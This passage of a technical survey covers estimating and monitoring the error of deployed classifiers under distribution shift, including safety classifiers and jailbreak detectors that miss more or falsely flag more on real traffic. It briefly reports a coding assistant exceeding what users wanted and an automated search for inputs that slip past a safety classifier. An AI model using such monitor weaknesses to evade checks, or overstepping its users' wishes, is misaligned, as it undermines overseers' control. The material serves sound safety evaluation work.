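Training for robustness made the models less helpful. On a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama3-8B's compliance score fell from 0.660 to 0.464. Training with embedding perturbations alone gave the same score, so the generated prompts don't seem to be responsible for the drop. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with embedding perturbations alone, and to 0.464 when generated prompts were added. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed for either model.

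When Hu and colleagues also raised the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the generated-prompt attack on Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. (The table has 32% for 16 prompts, apparently because that model complied with more harmless requests.) They present the fall as evidence for the theorem, but ε measures how far the generator's distribution is from the real one, and drawing more prompts from the same generator doesn't change it. The extra prompts instead reduce the generalization penalty, which the theorem leaves out.

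Another experiment compared training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts with training on the 16 least effective. At equal compliance, the attack succeeded in 22% of cases after training on the most effective prompts and 61% after training on the least effective. The rate was 54% after training on one effective prompt per behaviour, still lower than with 16 ineffective ones. Training on effective prompts clearly helps, but such prompts are not necessarily similar to real ones, and the experiment did not include a random selection for comparison.

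A direct test of the theorem would be to train a separate model on each of several generators' prompts, estimate each generator's distance from a collection of real harmful prompts, and check whether the closer generators gave more robustness on the real prompts. Sehwag and colleagues ran the equivalent test on images. A distance that allows for small perturbations predicted how much robustness each generator gave, but the accuracy of an ordinary domain classifier did not. For prompts, too, a measure that treats close paraphrases as near each other may be more informative than total variation.

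## Checking the risk on deployment data

Every method so far relies on an assumption about how the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q differ. To find out whether the method worked, a developer has to measure the model's error on labeled deployment data or, if there are no labels, look for signs that the assumption has failed.

### How many labels are enough

The direct check is to draw deployment examples at random, label them and compute the model's average loss. For n independent examples with losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from R_Q:

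probability that |average loss − R_Q| ≥ ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this probability to 0.05 and ε to 0.02 gives

n = ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.02²) ≈ 4,612

About 4,600 labels are therefore enough to estimate an error rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. This holds for any model, any number of features and any kind of shift. For the request filter, by contrast, a total variation distance of 0.49 only guarantees that the error in traffic is at most 54%. To get a margin of 2 points from the total variation bound, the developer would have to know that the distance is at most 0.02, which they can't establish from samples alone.

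Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an error rate of 50%. If the error is near 8%, a normal approximation gives a requirement of only about 700 labels. A developer who uses the same labels to choose among ten models needs more, about 7,500 by Hoeffding's inequality, because the model with the lowest measured error may have scored well by chance. If annotators mislabel 1% of requests, the estimate can be off by another percentage point, however many requests they label.

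The overall error rate is much easier to estimate than the miss rate. When 1% of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 4,612 requests contains about 46 harmful ones, enough to estimate the miss rate only to within about 20 points. Estimating it to within 2 points would take about 460,000 random requests. Labelling only flagged requests takes few labels and shows how many flags are correct, but it can't measure how many harmful requests the filter misses. With the filter's 2% miss rate, about one unflagged request in 4,555 is harmful.

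### Monitoring the error over time

A developer who receives new labels every week will want to check the error each time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one check at a sample size fixed in advance. With repeated checks, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The developer computes an upper bound U on R_P from held-out training data, and updates a lower bound L on R_Q with each new deployment label. The alarm goes off when

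L > U + tolerance

If the true increase in risk is within the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, for example 5%, even if monitoring never stops.

One of their bounds comes from an imaginary bet. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 10%. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 40. Reaching 40 times the stake at any point is therefore good evidence that the error rate is above 10%. Repeating the calculation for other error rates gives the lower bound L.

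The tolerance separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, such as the software update that adds a version number the filter ignores. Alarms about harmless shifts would lead to pointless investigations or retraining, and after enough of them, people may start ignoring alarms. Tests that only detect a change in inputs can't make this distinction, and they can also give false alarms when the traffic is varied but hasn't shifted. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that the false-alarm rate of one common test for a change in distribution rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic unless someone recalibrated the test on representative traffic.

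Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a digit classifier trained on clean images, with a tolerance of 10 points. They altered the images in three ways, by blurring the digits, drawing zigzags over them or shifting their position. Only the shift in position consistently raised the error beyond the tolerance, although it looks the least serious to a person. In another test with three levels of fog, only the heaviest was consistently harmful.

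The size of the held-out sample limits how small an increase in risk the method can detect. In their simulations, 1,000 held-out examples put U about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would be about 7.5 points above the measured error, so an increase of 6 points would probably never trigger an alarm, no matter how many deployment labels arrived.

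If the risk drifts, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long period of low risk can delay detection of a recent increase. Suppose the error is 5% for the first 10,000 labels and then jumps to 15%. The running average reaches 10% only after another 10,000 labels. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which then limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever having one.

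The developer also has to monitor the right loss. If attackers reword all their requests so that the filter misses them, its overall error barely rises, and only a test on the miss rate would raise an alarm.

### Predicting deployment accuracy from held-out accuracy

Without deployment labels, any estimate of R_Q depends on an assumption. Under label shift, for example, the developer can estimate the label proportions and reweight held-out training data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, use such weights to correct prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. The guarantee is exact if the weights are exact, but with estimated weights it holds only in the limit of large samples.

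Another approach relies on an empirical relationship between models' accuracy on held-out training data and their accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared the two accuracies. After a probit transform, which converts each accuracy to a point on the standard normal distribution, the models often lay close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for 219 models on a new version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

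The line relating held-out accuracy to deployment accuracy usually differs from the line of equal accuracy, so the developer has to fit it by measuring at least a few models on labeled deployment data. Suppose one model has 84.1% accuracy on held-out data and 69.1% in deployment, and another has 93.3% and 84.1%. On the probit scale these are the points (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 1). For a new model with 97.7% held-out accuracy, which is 2 on this scale, the line through these points predicts a deployment accuracy of 1.5, or 93.3%. The total variation bound allows a much wider range because it has to hold for every possible model.

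But the pattern has exceptions. On tissue images from a new hospital, the accuracy of models with 95% held-out accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, whose line explained only 54% of the variation.

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) give a further reason for caution in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They adapted CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and their captions, to new tasks, and it sometimes reached nearly perfect held-out accuracy. But even mild shifts of a kind rare in its pretraining data reduced its accuracy disproportionately compared with models trained from scratch.

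The correlation can also reverse. On the balanced training data, the phrase filter is more accurate than a filter that never flags anything, but on deployment traffic it is less accurate.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can measure without labels how often two models disagree on deployment inputs. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so under every kind of shift their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 20% of deployment inputs, at least one of them has an error rate of at least 10%.

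Agreement is much weaker evidence, because two models can make the same mistakes. For an upper bound, the developer needs a model h′ whose error is known to be low:

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h′) + share of deployment inputs on which h and h′ disagree

Alternatively, the developer can assume that the correct labelling rule belongs to the model class and is the same in training and deployment. The correct rule is then one of the models that make no training errors, so the deployment error of any such model is at most its largest disagreement with another such model on the deployment data. In the thermometer example, the rules without training errors disagree only on the deployment reading 0.49, which gives the same 2% limit as the class-based bound. If the deployment labels are reversed, the assumption is false and the limit no longer holds, even though the rules disagree no more than before.

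For large networks, finding the largest disagreement is hard, and training a handful of networks may not reveal it. A second model can still help detect errors. Leong attacked a safety classifier with an automated search for text that it would wrongly pass as safe. Disagreement with a second classifier, Llama Guard, exposed 37 of the 49 inputs that got past the first, and the best alternative exposed 46. The search had not targeted Llama Guard, so an attacker who knew about both classifiers might do better.

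### Learners that can refuse to certify

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and may either return a classifier or refuse. With high probability, the learner must meet two conditions:

1. If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error on deployment data is at most ε.
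2. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it returns a classifier.

The learner may refuse when the shift is harmless, so a refusal isn't evidence that a model will fail. The first condition assumes that one rule in the class labels both datasets correctly. Without this assumption, the error guarantee has to include a multiple of the joint error λ, and unlabelled data can't show whether λ is small.

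One of their methods checks how many deployment inputs fall in the region where rules consistent with the training data disagree, and refuses to return a classifier if too many do. Another compares moments, which are averages of products of up to k features. If these match closely between training and deployment inputs, the learner fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This avoids estimating the total variation distance, because the moments only need to capture differences that matter to the class of rules. However, with 100 features and products of up to four, there are already about 4.6 million averages to compare.

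The results cover simple classes, such as linear classifiers and small decision trees, when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as the normal. For some other classes, Klivans and colleagues prove that certification takes exponentially more time than ordinary learning. The results don't cover a neural network that filters requests, so for now the framework is more useful as a standard for what a certificate should mean than as a way to certify such a network.

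### Test sets that give the wrong impression

Developers often test for robustness by altering held-out examples or using a second dataset, but their results may hold only for that degree of shift. Li and colleagues trained networks on digit images with little or no noise, then tested them at ten noise levels. For each training method, the table shows the average accuracy of the three models that did best at a noise level of 0.32, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Mixup, CAD and VREx are methods meant to help models generalize to new kinds of data. Mixup does this by training on blends of images.

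| Network and method | Noise 0.32 | Noise 0.40 | Noise 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

With VREx, the larger network lost half its accuracy from one shift level to the next. On the small network, CAD was slightly better than Mixup at the first level but more than 10 points worse at the third. Selecting models by their score at 0.32 probably exaggerates the drops a little, since some of those models will have scored well there by chance. Testing only at the strongest level isn't a solution, because training on strongly shifted data sometimes reduced accuracy under milder shifts.

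A test set can also give a misleading estimate of deployment risk because it comes from the same source as the training or tuning data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training) in a language model's internal activity. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, so that it would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. When the detector monitored Llama-2, the same threshold flagged 23.6% and 20.0% of harmless prompts in two collections of real users' prompts. Testing on more prompts from the curated collection would not have revealed this increase. Suppose 1% of traffic consisted of attacks and the detector caught 96.5% of them, its average in the study. If the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 5% to 23.6%, the share of flagged prompts that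 were attacks would fall from 16% to 4%.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested probes on different distributions from those used for training and setting thresholds. Their probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. One likely reason is that many probes average their scores over the whole input, so a short harmful passage has little effect in a long document.

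### Synthetic tests and real traffic

Laboratories rarely publish a safety classifier's error rates on both synthetic and real data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both for a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by a coding assistant. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic dangerous actions and 17% of 52 real ones, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. Although the sample of real dangerous actions was small, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the synthetic cases were attempts to leak data, while in the real ones the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using synthetic data. The real cases also include only actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged later,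 so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

False alarms can be equally hard to predict. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that a classifier for nuclear weapons queries caught 94.8% of them in tests on synthetic prompts, with no false positives. In real traffic, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, though it judged the overall performance to be good and gave no error rate. The test was too small to rule out a damaging rate of false alarms. The classifier's accuracy of 96.2% implies that only about 27% of the test prompts were harmless. If there were 500 prompts in total, the true false positive rate could still be about 2%, which could produce far more false alarms than correct flags when dangerous queries are rare.

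Outside researchers usually have no access to real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested public conversations as a substitute at OpenAI. They had five of the company's models answer about 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in production. The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about three. That is accurate enough to tell rare failures from common ones, but not to check whether an error rate has risen by 2 points. For behaviours connected with tool use and long tasks, which the old conversations hardly contain, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

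### Choosing a check

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can get deployment labels.

1. If labels are available, label a random sample before relying on any other check. Even 200 labels give the error rate to within 10 points, which is enough to catch a gross failure, and 4,600 give it to within 2. Where misses are rare but costly, collect extra harmful examples from deployment to measure the miss rate separately.
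2. If labels keep arriving, run a sequential test on the loss that matters, with the tolerance set at the smallest increase that would justify retraining or withdrawing the model.
3. If there are only unlabelled inputs, use them to look for trouble. Compare the predictions of several models, and estimate the label proportions if label shift is plausible. When a check gives a warning, pay for labels. When none does, the error may still have risen, so don't report the model as safe on that basis.
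4. If there are no deployment data yet, test on sources that played no part in training or in setting thresholds, at several degrees of shift, and plan for the worst result. Then run the model on a small share of traffic without letting it act, and label a random sample of its decisions before extending its use.
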